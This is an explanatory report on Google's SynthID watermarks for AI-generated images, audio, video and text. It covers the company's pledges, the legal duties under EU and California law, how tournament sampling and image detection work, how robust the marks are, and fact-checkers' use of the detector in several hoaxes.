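# SynthID and Google's promises to mark AI-generated content

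## What did Google promise about marking AI-generated content?

SynthID is a family of invisible watermarks for AI-generated images, video, audio and text. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, develops the watermarks, and Google builds them into the models and apps people use to make such content. Each watermark has a matching detector, which is software that checks whether the watermark is present. A SynthID detector finds only SynthID watermarks, so it gives the same result for an unmarked AI-generated picture as for an ordinary photograph.

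In July 2023, Google and six other companies promised the White House that they would make AI-generated audio and images identifiable. Google launched its SynthID watermark the next month for images from its Imagen model. It extended the watermark to audio in November 2023 with the music model Lyria, and to text and video in May 2024 with the Gemini chatbot and the video model Veo. Google has since made other promises, and since August 2026 the law in the European Union and California has required much of what the companies once offered voluntarily. Most of these promises are narrower than they sound when retold, so their exact wording matters.

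### Provenance, watermarks and metadata

Provenance is information about where a piece of content came from and how it was made or edited. Software can store that information alongside the content or inside it.

The main standard for storing information about a file's origin alongside its content comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry standards body. Under this standard, a program that makes or edits a picture records what it did, signs the record with a cryptographic key and attaches it to the file as metadata. These records are called Content Credentials and can include details such as the tool, the time and the list of edits. If somebody later changes the picture or the record, the signature no longer matches and a check will fail.

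C2PA (2024) calls this "tamper-resistant metadata", which is fair as far as alteration goes, but the metadata can still be deleted. A screenshot copies only what is on the screen, and a website can unintentionally drop the metadata when it re-saves an uploaded picture. The resulting file has no record. Most genuine photographs have none either, so a viewer can't use a missing record to judge whether a picture is AI-generated.

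A watermark is a signal in the content's own pixels, sound or choice of words. A screenshot copies the pixels, so it also copies the signal. But a watermark holds far less information than a metadata record, heavy editing can damage it, and only a matching detector can find it, whereas anyone with standard software can read Content Credentials. The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) concludes that in most cases neither technique is good enough alone and that providers should combine them. Plain text pasted into an email, however, has no file around it to hold metadata, so only the watermark can identify it as AI-generated.

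### The White House pledge of July 2023

Google made its first promise together with Amazon, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a list of eight voluntary commitments. The fifth concerns marking. It is one dense paragraph, and it contains four things that an outsider could test:

- A marking system. The companies agree to build "robust mechanisms" for marking the sound and pictures that their systems make. Provenance records will do, and so will watermarks.
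- An identifier. The mark "should include an identifier of the service or model" that made the content. It need not identify the user.
- A means of checking. The companies "will also develop tools or APIs" (an API is an interface through which other software can send queries) that can determine whether a given item came from their own system.
- Work with others. The companies will work with industry peers and standards bodies, "as appropriate", on a technical framework that helps people tell AI-generated audio and images from the rest.

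Companies promised that they *will* build the checking tool, but only that the mark *should* name the model, which is a weaker commitment. The text doesn't define "robust" with a list of edits that a mark must survive or a tolerable error rate. The clause on tools also doesn't specify who can use them, so on its own it would allow a checker that only Google's own staff could run. But the commitment's heading refers to mechanisms that "enable users to understand" whether content is AI-generated. The more sensible reading is therefore that users should have access to the tool, since they would learn nothing from one kept inside the company.

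Text is the largest omission, as the commitment refers throughout to "audio or visual content". DW's *AI*, a news report on the announcement, mistakenly listed text among the things the companies would watermark, although it also included a White House official's remark that the plan covered audio and visual content. Google therefore went beyond its 2023 promise when it began to watermark Gemini's text in 2024.

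The companies also excluded audiovisual content that people can readily distinguish from reality, and content whose design makes its AI origin obvious, giving the default voices of AI assistants as an example. An obvious cartoon is presumably excluded too, but it is unclear whether a slightly glossy portrait is.

The commitment covers publicly available systems "within scope" that a company introduces after it has developed its watermark. For Google, that means image systems from about August 2023 onward, and audio and video systems from a later date. The companies set no deadline for developing the watermark. "Within scope" means more powerful overall than the industry frontier of July 2023, for which the White House gave examples such as GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and, for images, DALL-E 2. This test works badly for audio and video, because the examples include no music or video generator,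 and it is hard to see how a music model could be "overall more powerful" than GPT-4. It seems fairer to compare each model with others of its kind, because otherwise one could argue that the pledge about audio covered no audio models, including Lyria.

The companies meant the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, but did not specify whose regulations. President Biden's executive order on AI was later rescinded, but this did not end the companies' commitments, which were not part of it.

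### How outside assessors scored it

The pledge is too loose to grade without interpreting it first. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough attempt. It splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applies them to the 16 companies that had signed by 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. They counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024.

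Google scored 76.7% overall, or 23 indicators out of 30, behind OpenAI (83.3%) and Anthropic (80.0%) and well above the average of 53%. It lost points on matters such as the security of model weights. On watermarking and provenance it scored 100%, on this basis:

| Indicator | What earned the point | Evidence for Google |
|---|---|---|
| Marking of audio | The company develops and implements provenance or watermarking for audio from its public models | Google developed SynthID |
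| Marking of visual content | The same, for visual content | Google developed SynthID |
| Checking tool | The company develops tools to verify whether content came from its own tools | SynthID, as its scientific paper describes it |
| Work with industry | The company works with others toward a standard technical framework | Google contributed to guidance on synthetic media from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit |

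The full mark means less than it appears to. The first two indicators still have the word "robust" in their names, but their criteria do not test robustness, so a fragile watermark would have earned the same points as a durable one. The researchers also did not measure what share of Google's output carried a mark. They had no indicator for the identifier of the service or model, which was one of the four testable parts of the promise. Google received the point for a checking tool based on evidence from 2024, although it did not open its checking website, SynthID Detector, until May 2025, and then only to selected testers.

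Fourteen of the 16 companies got full marks. Eight of those, including Anthropic, got the points by default because they had no flagship model that makes audio or images. The eight companies that do make such models still averaged 83.9%, and only Apple scored zero.

Wang and colleagues explain that they awarded points at a minimum standard because the White House had never defined what would count as enough. Their main complaint is that nobody set up a way to monitor the promises. An earlier check by MIT Technology Review, which they summarise, relied on the companies' own answers to a journalist and also found progress on watermarking. The two checks show that by the end of 2024 Google had built something of the kind it had promised, but they could not show how well it worked.

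### Two further promises in 2024

On 8 February 2024 Google joined the steering committee of C2PA. This was a step toward keeping its promise to work with industry peers. It committed Google to the metadata approach alongside its own watermark, but not to attaching Content Credentials to any particular product. In *How we're increasing transparency for gen AI content with the C2PA*, a post from later that year, Google called it "crucial" that people have access to information about how content was created and modified.

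Eight days after joining, Google signed an agreement at the Munich Security Conference on deceptive AI content in that year's elections. *Global*, a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, lists Google among 20 signatories. The agreement, *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (AI Elections Accord, 2024), cites both C2PA's standard and SynthID as examples of suitable technology. It committed signatories only to "working toward" machine-readable marks, "as appropriate", on realistic pictures, video and sound from their AI models. It exempted research demos and models mainly for business customers, and its commitments ran only through 2024.

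The Munich accord is weaker on marking than the White House pledge, in which companies at least agreed to build a system for marking content. The accord went further on distribution because signatories would also seek to detect deceptive election content on their own platforms, which for Google include YouTube.

### From promise to duty

The EU's AI Act turned marking into an obligation. Under Article 50(2), providers of AI systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The obligation covers text from the start and applies regardless of how powerful the model is.

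The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The grace period for systems already on the market by then ended on 2 December 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). For a company of Google's size, 3% of turnover is the larger amount.

Article 50(2) is short, and the details are in the Code of Practice that Bontcheva and her fellow experts drafted. The Code was published on 10 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, found the Code adequate in early July, and on 20 July the Commission published separate guidelines on interpreting Article 50. Google announced on 24 July that it was signing the Code, and the European Commission (2026) lists it as a signatory of the section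 for providers.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the underlying duty applies whether or not a company signs. Signatories can rely on the Code's measures to demonstrate compliance. According to the European Commission, a company that doesn't sign must show that its own measures are adequate, and national authorities will judge each case separately.

Google signed the code with reservations. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Massin (2026) warned on the company's behalf that more regulation could hurt European competitiveness and that many overlapping AI labels would confuse the people the rules are meant to help. The second concern has some merit for visible labels but little for the providers' section, because people see the marks it requires only if they look for them.

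In that section Bontcheva and colleagues ask for much more than the White House did:

- Images, audio and video must carry two layers of marking, digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. There is an exception for certain closed physical products whose output cannot leave the device.
- Free-form text longer than 200 tokens must carry a watermark. (A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which a language model writes.) One layer is enough here.
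- Providers must offer a detector free of charge, and to the general public wherever the public may encounter the content. They may reserve text detection for verified experts, such as fact-checkers and researchers, until it becomes more reliable.
- Marking and detection together must withstand ordinary handling, including compression, cropping, screenshots and even printing and scanning, and providers must also assess deliberate attacks.
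- By 2 February 2027 providers must make their detectors interoperable.

The last item addresses the problem that each watermark needs its own detector. Someone with a suspicious picture has to try one company's checker after another, as the press-standards body IPTC (2026) points out. Providers can solve this with a common interface that sends a query to the right detector, a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use, or a detector that several companies run together. Another method is acceptable if it achieves the same result.

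The Code sets no minimum score for robustness, and until recognised benchmarks exist, providers may test against their own. It is also laxer than the 2023 White House pledge about naming the AI system, since providers are merely "encouraged" to record the name, which a mark should include under the pledge.

California enacted its AI Transparency Act in 2024 as Senate Bill 942, and legislators later moved its start from January to 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU duty. The act applies to providers whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users. They must embed a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that gives the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. They must also give the public a free tool for checking content from their own systems. The act doesn't cover text, and neither did the White House pledge,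 so of these measures only the EU duty legally requires Google to watermark text.

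## How does SynthID mark content and find the mark again?

SynthID is two techniques under one name. For pictures, video and sound, software adds the watermark after a model has made the content. Text has no pixels to adjust, so its watermark has to go in while the language model is choosing its words. In both cases, detection produces a score, and somebody has to set the score at which content counts as watermarked.

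### Two networks for images

Google launched the image watermark in 2023 but explained its design in detail only two years later, when *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) described a pair of neural networks. The encoder takes a finished picture and returns a copy with slightly different pixels. The decoder takes any picture and gives it a score, which should be high if the watermark is there. The decoder doesn't need the original picture or the prompt, which a person checking a suspicious image won't have.

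Nobody designs the pattern by hand. Engineers train the networks so that the decoder can still find the mark after random edits, while the visible change to the picture stays below a limit:

$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\big[\ell(g(\tau(f(x))),+1)+\ell(g(\tau(x)),-1)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,f(x))\le\epsilon$$

Here *x* is an image, *f* the encoder, *g* the decoder and τ a random edit such as a crop, a rotation or JPEG compression. The loss ℓ is a penalty for a wrong answer. The +1 term penalises a missed watermark in an edited, marked image, and the −1 term penalises a false alarm on an edited image with no mark. 𝔼 is the average over many images and edits. Because training minimises the average penalty, it prepares the networks for ordinary handling and not for the worst edit an attacker could devise. The condition on the right limits the perceptual distance *d* between the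 original and the marked copy to at most ε.

The value of ε determines the trade-off between robustness, quality and payload, which is the string of bits that the watermark carries. A more visible mark survives heavier editing and can carry more bits, but it lowers the quality of the picture. Logos, pixel art and black-and-white photographs are harder to mark because they have few areas where a faint pattern would go unnoticed. If engineers insist on perfect invisibility in these pictures, the watermark becomes less robust overall.

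*d* is hard to measure. Gowal and colleagues found that automatic measures of image quality miss obvious flaws, particularly small ones, so they relied on people. During development, team members looked at an original and its marked copy side by side and guessed which was which. The target was a success rate within 10 points of chance (50%). Outside raters saw one picture at a time, as an ordinary viewer would, and looked for flaws. In Google's test of SynthID-O, the version it offers to partner companies, raters gave 10,000 ratings on 1,000 generated images, with half the ratings for marked copies. The watermark added fewer visible flaws than any rival system tested.

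### Why Google marks the finished picture

Other researchers have built watermarks into the image generator itself, in some cases without reducing image quality. An encoder that alters a finished picture always slightly reduces its quality and adds computing time, which Google wants to keep to a single-digit percentage of the time taken to generate the picture.

Gowal and colleagues accepted these drawbacks mainly for organisational reasons. Google has many image models and keeps replacing them. A built-in watermark is tied to one model's design, so Google would need a growing collection of detectors and have to run all of them on every upload. A separate encoder can put the same kind of mark on any model's output. Engineers can also update it or turn it off without changing the generator.

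This only partly solves the problem of old versions. Google can replace a decoder quickly, but a picture already in circulation keeps its original mark, which later detectors must still recognise.

### Finding the mark and reading the payload

The payload can record which model or customer made a picture, so the identifier mentioned in the White House pledge would naturally go there. SynthID-O carries 136 bits in a 512-by-512-pixel image, far more than needed to give every model and customer a unique number.

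Reading all 136 bits correctly is much harder than detecting that a watermark exists. If each bit in an edited picture independently has a 99% chance of being read correctly, the chance of reading all of them correctly is 0.99 to the power of 136, or about 25%, even though the watermark would still be clearly detectable. Engineers can add redundant bits to correct some errors, but that leaves fewer bits for the message.

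SynthID-O has a detection score separate from the payload. Many other systems detect a watermark by counting how many bits match an expected code, which works only if the checker has the code in advance. With thousands of customers, the checker would have to try thousands of codes, and each attempt would add another chance of a false match. A separate score avoids this and lets the software skip the payload when it only needs to detect whether a mark is present.

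### How a score becomes a verdict

A raw score of, say, 3.2 means nothing by itself. Gowal and colleagues interpret it by comparison with a calibration set, a collection of images that they know to be unmarked. They count how many of those images score at least as high as the upload and calculate

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number scoring at least as high}}{1+\text{number of calibration images}}$$

If 4 of 9,999 unmarked images score at least as high as the tested image, then *p* = (1 + 4) / 10,000 = 0.0005. About five in 10,000 unmarked images would score that high. If the service's limit for false positives is 0.1%, or at most one unmarked image in 1,000 wrongly flagged, it reports a watermark because 0.0005 is below 0.001.

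The figure of 0.0005 is not the probability that this particular image is unmarked, which also depends on what share of uploaded images are marked. The guarantee holds only if the calibration images resemble the uploads. Engineers can make the calibration set more realistic by including edited copies. In theory this doubles the guaranteed limit on false positives, but Gowal and colleagues never saw the rate rise in practice. The size of the set also determines the lowest possible *p*, which is 0.0001 with 9,999 images.

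The system can also run the same test against images known to be marked. Suppose an upload's score gives *p* = 0.02 against the unmarked set and 0.03 against the marked set. With a threshold of 1% for each, the detector can't rule out either explanation. A heavily edited watermarked picture might well give this result. The detector can then abstain, which keeps both kinds of error within their limits but leaves some people without an answer.

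### Video and audio

For video, SynthID adapts the image method and marks the pixels of every frame, according to Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024). For audio from the music model Lyria, SynthID converts the sound wave into a spectrogram, a picture of how its frequencies change over time. It adds the watermark to that picture and turns the result back into sound (Google DeepMind, 2023).

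A video's soundtrack has its own mark. PPC Land, a marketing news site, notes that Gemini can therefore find a watermark in ten seconds of a clip's audio but none in its images. That could happen if somebody put a synthetic voice over real footage.

Google has published little else about its audio and video watermarks. Its announcements give no payload sizes or error rates for either, and Gowal and colleagues tested only still images, though they say their lessons about deployment carry over to audio. Outsiders can't check the audio and video watermarks against a published design, as they can for images and text.

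### Tournament sampling for text

At each step a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and sampling software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, changed only the draw and left the model alone. Their method, tournament sampling, works like this:

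1. The software combines a secret key with the four preceding tokens to produce a seed. The seed looks random, but anyone with the key and the same four tokens can reproduce it.
2. From the seed, the software gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round of the contest.
3. It draws candidates using the model's own probabilities: two candidates for a one-round contest, four for two rounds, eight for three. The same token can come up more than once.
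4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair the one with the higher score for that round goes through, and chance settles ties. The last candidate left becomes the next token.

Raschka's (2026) slides on text watermarking list four possible next words for the opening "The weather today is cold and". The probabilities below are his, and the scores are invented for a two-round contest.

| Token | Model's probability | Round 1 score | Round 2 score | Probability with these scores |
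|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 50% | 0 | 1 | 41% |
| overcast | 30% | 1 | 0 | 23% |
| gloomy | 15% | 1 | 1 | 35% |
| cloudy | 5% | 0 | 0 | 1% |

Suppose the software draws four words: grey, overcast, grey and gloomy. In round 1, overcast beats one grey and gloomy beats the other, each by 1 to 0. In round 2, gloomy beats overcast by 1 to 0, and the model writes "gloomy". A reader would notice nothing odd about the word, but it scored 1 in both rounds, and such scores add up over a long text.

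The last column shows how far these scores tilt the choice. It comes from a formula in *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text* (2026). If *p*(*w*) is a token's probability before a round, *g*(*w*) its score and *r* the total probability of all tokens that score 1, then its probability after the round is

$$p'(w)=p(w)\,[1+g(w)-r]$$

This also explains why the watermark need not distort the writing. Each score is a fair coin flip, so *g*(*w*) and *r* both average one half over all possible seeds. The bracket therefore averages 1, and on average each word keeps the probability the model gave it. After different preceding words, the scores might favour "cloudy" instead. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates the general theorem that these probabilities are preserved on average for any number of rounds, as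 long as each match has two candidates. Larger matches would strengthen the watermark but skew the model's choices. Google uses the undistorted version in Gemini.

Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Actually holding a 30-round contest would require more than a billion candidates for each token, but software can apply the formula 30 times instead. This raised the time per token from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds on Gemma 7B, one of Google's open models.

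If the same four-token context recurs, so does the seed, and the software would favour the same next word again. This can trap a model in a loop, so SynthID skips the watermark when a context has already appeared in the response. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), an audit of a commercial language model, points out that an outsider can therefore suppress the mark at a chosen position by repeating the context. That can help an auditor study whether a model uses such a watermark, but it can't establish where a given essay came from.

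### Why short or predictable text is hard to detect

To check a text, the detector uses the key to recompute every token's scores, then averages them. It doesn't need the language model. In unmarked text, each score is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the average should be close to 0.5.

The average score should be higher in marked text. In a simplified contest with a single round, if the two candidates are different tokens, the winner scores 0 only when both do. That happens a quarter of the time, so winners average 0.75. If both candidates are the same token, the average stays at 0.5. If they are the same half the time, marked text averages 0.625.

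The longer the text, the more reliably a detector can distinguish that gap of 0.125 from chance. The standard error, a measure of how far an average typically strays by chance, is 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of tokens. At 200 tokens it is about 0.035, so the gap is about 3.5 standard errors, and unmarked text would score that high roughly three times in 10,000. At 20 tokens the gap is only 1.1 standard errors, and unmarked text would reach it about 13% of the time, too often for the score to justify an accusation.

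Predictable text has the same problem at any length. If the model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%, the two candidates match 82% of the time and the marked average drops to 0.545. Detecting the watermark as clearly as in the 200-token example would then take about 1,500 tokens. In the extreme case, one token has a probability of 100% and there is no watermark. Google DeepMind's examples are a question about the capital of France and a request to recite a Wordsworth poem.

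The real system does better than this sketch because 30 rounds provide more evidence per token. Each round adds less than the one before, though, because every round reduces the remaining freedom of choice. The Decoder reported Google DeepMind's claim that the method can work on as few as three sentences. That seems believable for fiction, but not for three sentences of dates and names. As with images, the detector can abstain when the evidence is weak.

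### The test on Gemini's users

Before deploying the text watermark, Google tested whether users would notice it. Dathathri and colleagues sent a random fraction of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to the same model without the watermark, then compared the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on nearly 20 million responses.

The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate was 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. (Both rates are shares of the same total, so the differences should be equal in size. Rounding probably explains the mismatch.)

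Random assignment makes this good evidence that the watermark doesn't make answers worse in a way users object to. The test is less sensitive than "20 million" suggests, because only rated responses count toward the result and a thumbs-up is a crude measure of writing. In a smaller study that partly addresses these limits, raters compared marked and unmarked answers from Gemma 7B to 3,000 questions, side by side, and showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. Neither study measured how often the detector finds the mark.

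### What Google open-sourced

In October 2024 Google released the text method for anyone to use. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024) announced a production version in Transformers, the company's widely used software library for language models. Google DeepMind published separate research code, *SynthID Text*, with demonstration keys and several detectors. The simplest detector takes the plain average described above. Developers have to train a stronger one on marked and unmarked examples, separately for each key.

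The release doesn't include the keys that Google uses for Gemini. Developers "introduce their own private key", as Google DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli told Axios in *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024). In practice, the key is a list of 20 to 30 random numbers, one for each round. If someone runs the open-source detector on Gemini's text with a list other than Google's, the scores it computes are unrelated to those that guided Gemini's output. Their average comes out near 0.5, as it would for text without a watermark.

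Google has good reason to keep Gemini's keys secret, because anyone who had them could put Google's mark on text that Gemini never wrote. Hugging Face similarly warns developers to store their settings privately so that others can't copy their watermark. But without Google's keys, outsiders can use the published method only to study the watermark and build their own, not to check Gemini's output. Anthropic's Claude now uses tournament sampling too, according to Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text*, but a detector with Google's keys wouldn't work on Claude's text unless the companies shared keys.

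Anyone who wants to check a passage for Gemini's mark therefore depends on Google to run the detector. The early portal described in Google's *SynthID Detector* accepted text. Simons (2026) reported in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that the version Google opened to everyone in October 2026 checks images, video and audio. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* page doesn't list text among the files that version accepts.

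## How far can a detection result be trusted?

A detector can miss a watermark or report one that isn't there. The best figures on both errors come from Google's own test of SynthID-O, its image watermark for partner companies. Reports from journalists and fact-checkers are less systematic, but they cover the tools the public uses.

### Google's test on edited pictures

Gowal and colleagues put the watermark on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection that researchers often use to test image software. They then altered the marked copies with 30 kinds of edit, including compression, geometric changes and image effects. They did the same with rival watermarks and set each detector's threshold so that it would wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked images. They needed the same error rate for a fair comparison because a detector can catch more marks just by flagging more images.

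SynthID-O's detector found 99.98% of the marked images when the strength of the edit was random, and 99.72% at the strongest setting. The next best method found 90.62% and 83.37%. Combining edits at full strength lowered SynthID-O's rate to 98.06%, which raised its misses from 28 to 194 per 10,000 marked images.

These are very good results, but Google ran the test itself on the partner version and has published no such figures for the version in its own products. Gowal and colleagues also picked the edits by hand and set their maximum strength at roughly the point where a picture would look heavily tampered with. That limit is sensible, because a badly mangled picture fools fewer people. But they had probably trained SynthID-O on similar edits, while the developers of rival systems may have trained theirs on different ones.

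A high average can also include a much lower score on one type of edit. The 99.72% average for SynthID-O's detector across 30 edits could, for example, come from 100% on 29 of them and 91.6% on the other.

Outside Google, Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026) also calls the watermark durable, but adds that it doesn't solve the problem of AI misinformation.

### Deliberate removal

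Google's test used everyday picture edits, so it can't show how well the mark survives deliberate attempts to remove it. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and aim to make the main attacks as difficult and expensive as they can.

In August, outside researchers Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) reported in *MarkNull* that they had defeated the watermark in all 20 SynthID images they tested, with little visible damage. Twenty images are too few to give a precise success rate, but if the true rate were below about 86%, the attack would succeed on all 20 less than 5% of the time. In spring 2026, a developer also claimed to have reverse-engineered the image watermark, but Google denied it, according to TechYes' *Google synthid ai watermarking system reverse engineered*.

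Gowal and colleagues also worry about forgery, in which somebody puts the mark on a picture that Google's AI did not generate or edit. A politician caught in an embarrassing photograph could then point to the watermark and call the photograph fake. They discuss several defences, including giving the encoder only to trusted customers and limiting how many queries the detector accepts per second.

### Text after rewriting

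Text is easier to alter than a picture because anyone can reword a sentence. When Google DeepMind (2024) announced the text watermark, it acknowledged that the mark can survive mild paraphrasing but that thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce the detector's confidence.

Editing a marked text weakens detection because each token's score depends on that token and the four before it, so changing one token can spoil five scores. Suppose an editor replaces 10% of the tokens at random. Any given run of five tokens then has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of surviving intact. In the earlier simplified example of a 200-token text, this edit would lower the marked text's average score from 3.5 standard errors above chance to 2.1, a level that about 2% of unmarked texts would also reach. If the editor replaces 30% of the tokens, only 17% of the runs survive, and more than a quarter of unmarked texts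 would score as high as the edited text.

The real system gathers more evidence from each token, so it can tolerate more editing than this. Translation, however, replaces nearly every token and leaves almost nothing to detect. A student who translates an essay into another language and back may well remove the watermark without knowing it was there. According to a Nature editorial quoted in Columbia Journalism Review, it is still comparatively easy for a determined person to remove a text watermark.

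### Two hoaxes with a watermark

Fact-checkers have nevertheless found the image watermark useful, mostly because people who spread fake pictures often don't try to remove it. In January 2026, after the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, fake pictures of his arrest spread quickly. Particle.news' *Fact-Checkers Expose AI Fakes of Maduro Capture* reports that the British fact-checking charity Full Fact found a SynthID mark in one that supposedly showed him being led from a plane, and that the digital forensics expert Hany Farid confirmed it was AI-made. The creator of a viral picture of the capture told the news agency AFP that he had made it with Gemini, cropped out a watermark (presumably the visible one) and posted it on X. Such admissions are valuable because outsiders can rarely find out how a viral picture was made and check whether a detector was right.

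A hoax about the US senator Mitch McConnell drew more attention in July. McConnell had gone into hospital after an emergency call on 14 June and had hardly appeared in public since. A picture then spread on Reddit and X that seemed to show him in a hospital bed, in distress and covered in tubes. The fact-checking site Snopes found a SynthID watermark in it on 8 July, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). People had taken screenshots of the picture and reposted them on several platforms, but the mark survived, as The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reported. (The title overlooks the Maduro pictures.)

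SynthID is Google's technology, but OpenAI started adding SynthID marks to its own images in May 2026. In *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*, written for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, Payne (2026) ran a copy of the picture from X through OpenAI's checker. The checker found a SynthID mark, which suggests that the picture was made with OpenAI's tools. Payne also noticed merging tubes, waxy skin and distorted monitors, and found no credible news report that McConnell was on life support. This other evidence would have made a strong case against the picture even without the watermark, though a reader who couldn't judge the tubing from a small screenshot might have doubted it.

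Screenshots don't always keep a detectable mark. In a small test for eWeek, OpenAI's checker recognised an original ChatGPT image but missed a screenshot of it. Gemini recognised a cropped picture from Google's model. Neither company's tool recognised the other's picture, so someone who checked the McConnell hoax only with Gemini might have concluded that it carried no mark.

Four days after Snopes identified the fake, McConnell's office released a genuine photograph of him in a rehabilitation facility with his wife, Elaine Chao. X users quickly claimed that it was AI-generated or dated from his 2023 hospital stay. McCullough (2026), in *Social media users spread conspiracy theories about Mitch McConnell after photo release*, checked the photograph for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Google's and OpenAI's tools found no mark, but this couldn't prove the photograph real, so McCullough also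 asked several digital forensics experts, who saw no evidence of AI generation. Defending the real photograph took more work than discrediting the fake, for which a watermark had been enough within a day or so.

### Three answers about one picture

For most of 2026, the public could check a file for Google's watermark only by asking the Gemini chatbot. The chatbot sends the file to the detector and then puts the result into words, and either step can introduce errors beyond the detector's own.

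On 22 January 2026 the White House posted a picture of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears during her arrest. Less than an hour earlier, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had posted the same scene, with Levy Armstrong composed. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* (2026) describes what happened when its reporters asked Gemini to look for a SynthID mark:

1. Gemini's first answer was that Google's AI had probably made or altered the White House picture. It gave the same result for a cropped and re-encoded copy, and identified Noem's version as the apparent original. The Intercept published a story on that basis.
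2. Google then said that it couldn't reproduce the result. When the reporters tried again, Gemini's answer didn't mention SynthID at all. It called the picture "an authentic photograph" and described Levy Armstrong as looking stoic.
3. Less than an hour later, Gemini reported that a SynthID analysis had found no sign of Google's AI, and added that the tool couldn't rule out other AI products.

Somebody had certainly doctored the picture. The White House didn't dispute it, and Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was present, said she hadn't cried. But nobody outside Google can tell whether the first answer was a false alarm or the third was a miss. The second answer looks like a different kind of failure. "Stoic" fits Noem's photograph and not the one in question, so the chatbot may have mixed up the two pictures and may never have run the detector. Google's spokesperson said the company was trying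 to understand the discrepancy but in the end had no explanation.

Six months later, Lead Stories found a reproducible fault. *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results* describes an experiment that Schenk set up after receiving contradictory answers about a single video. He used a robot picture made with Gemini, a phone photograph of himself, and a short video of each. In four separate chats, he uploaded one file, asked whether it had a SynthID watermark, then uploaded its counterpart and asked again. Two chats began with the AI-generated file and two with the real one.

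In all four, Gemini repeated the first file's result for the second. It therefore reported a real photograph as marked if it followed an AI-generated one, and an AI-generated one as clean if it followed a real one. Several colleagues saw the same pattern with other files, and it held even when the first file was a picture and the second a video. Each time, a message said that Gemini was contacting a verification tool, so Schenk suspected that the mix-up happened between the detector and the chatbot's reply.

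Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had fixed the fault worldwide, and Schenk's own tests appeared to confirm this. It is unclear how long the fault had existed. Anyone who checked several files in one chat before the fix should probably check them again. The fault doesn't readily explain The Intercept's first result, because Gemini gave different answers for the files in that chat.

None of this contradicts Google's laboratory figures. Gowal and colleagues measured how well a decoder finds a mark, while Schenk found a fault in the product around the decoder. But users see only the final answer, and an unreliable chatbot makes that answer unreliable even if the decoder is perfect.

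### False alarms on apparently real photographs

Google reduced that risk when it opened a separate checking website to everyone. Kohli (2026) announced the site on 7 October in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. Two weeks later, Full Fact (2026) reported that the detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied this. Google updated the detector after the investigation.

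A denial doesn't prove a false alarm, because a politician may not know that an assistant touched up a photograph on a phone, or that the phone used AI to do it. Google Photos has put SynthID marks on pictures edited with one of its generative tools since February 2025. Still, five such cases within two weeks of the public launch are a bad sign, and Google's decision to change the detector suggests that it saw something to correct. If the change made the detector stricter about what counts as a mark, it will also miss more marked pictures that have been heavily edited.

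Even a tiny error rate produces many false alarms when people check enough files. Google tested SynthID-O at a false positive rate of 0.1%. If the public detector had the same rate and people uploaded 900,000 unmarked files, it would wrongly flag about 900 of them.

How much that matters depends on how many marked files arrive with them. Suppose the detector finds nearly all of these:

| Unmarked uploads | Marked uploads | False alarms | Correct detections | Share of positive results that are wrong |
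|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900,000 | 100,000 | 900 | about 100,000 | about 1% |
| 900,000 | 9,000 | 900 | about 9,000 | about 9% |
| 900,000 | 900 | 900 | about 900 | about 50% |

The detector is equally accurate in every row, but a positive result is much weaker evidence in the last one. The top rows probably fit someone who checks only pictures that already look suspicious. The lower rows are a better fit for a newsroom that scans every press photograph it receives, or a campaign volunteer who runs all of an opponent's photographs through the detector looking for a scandal.

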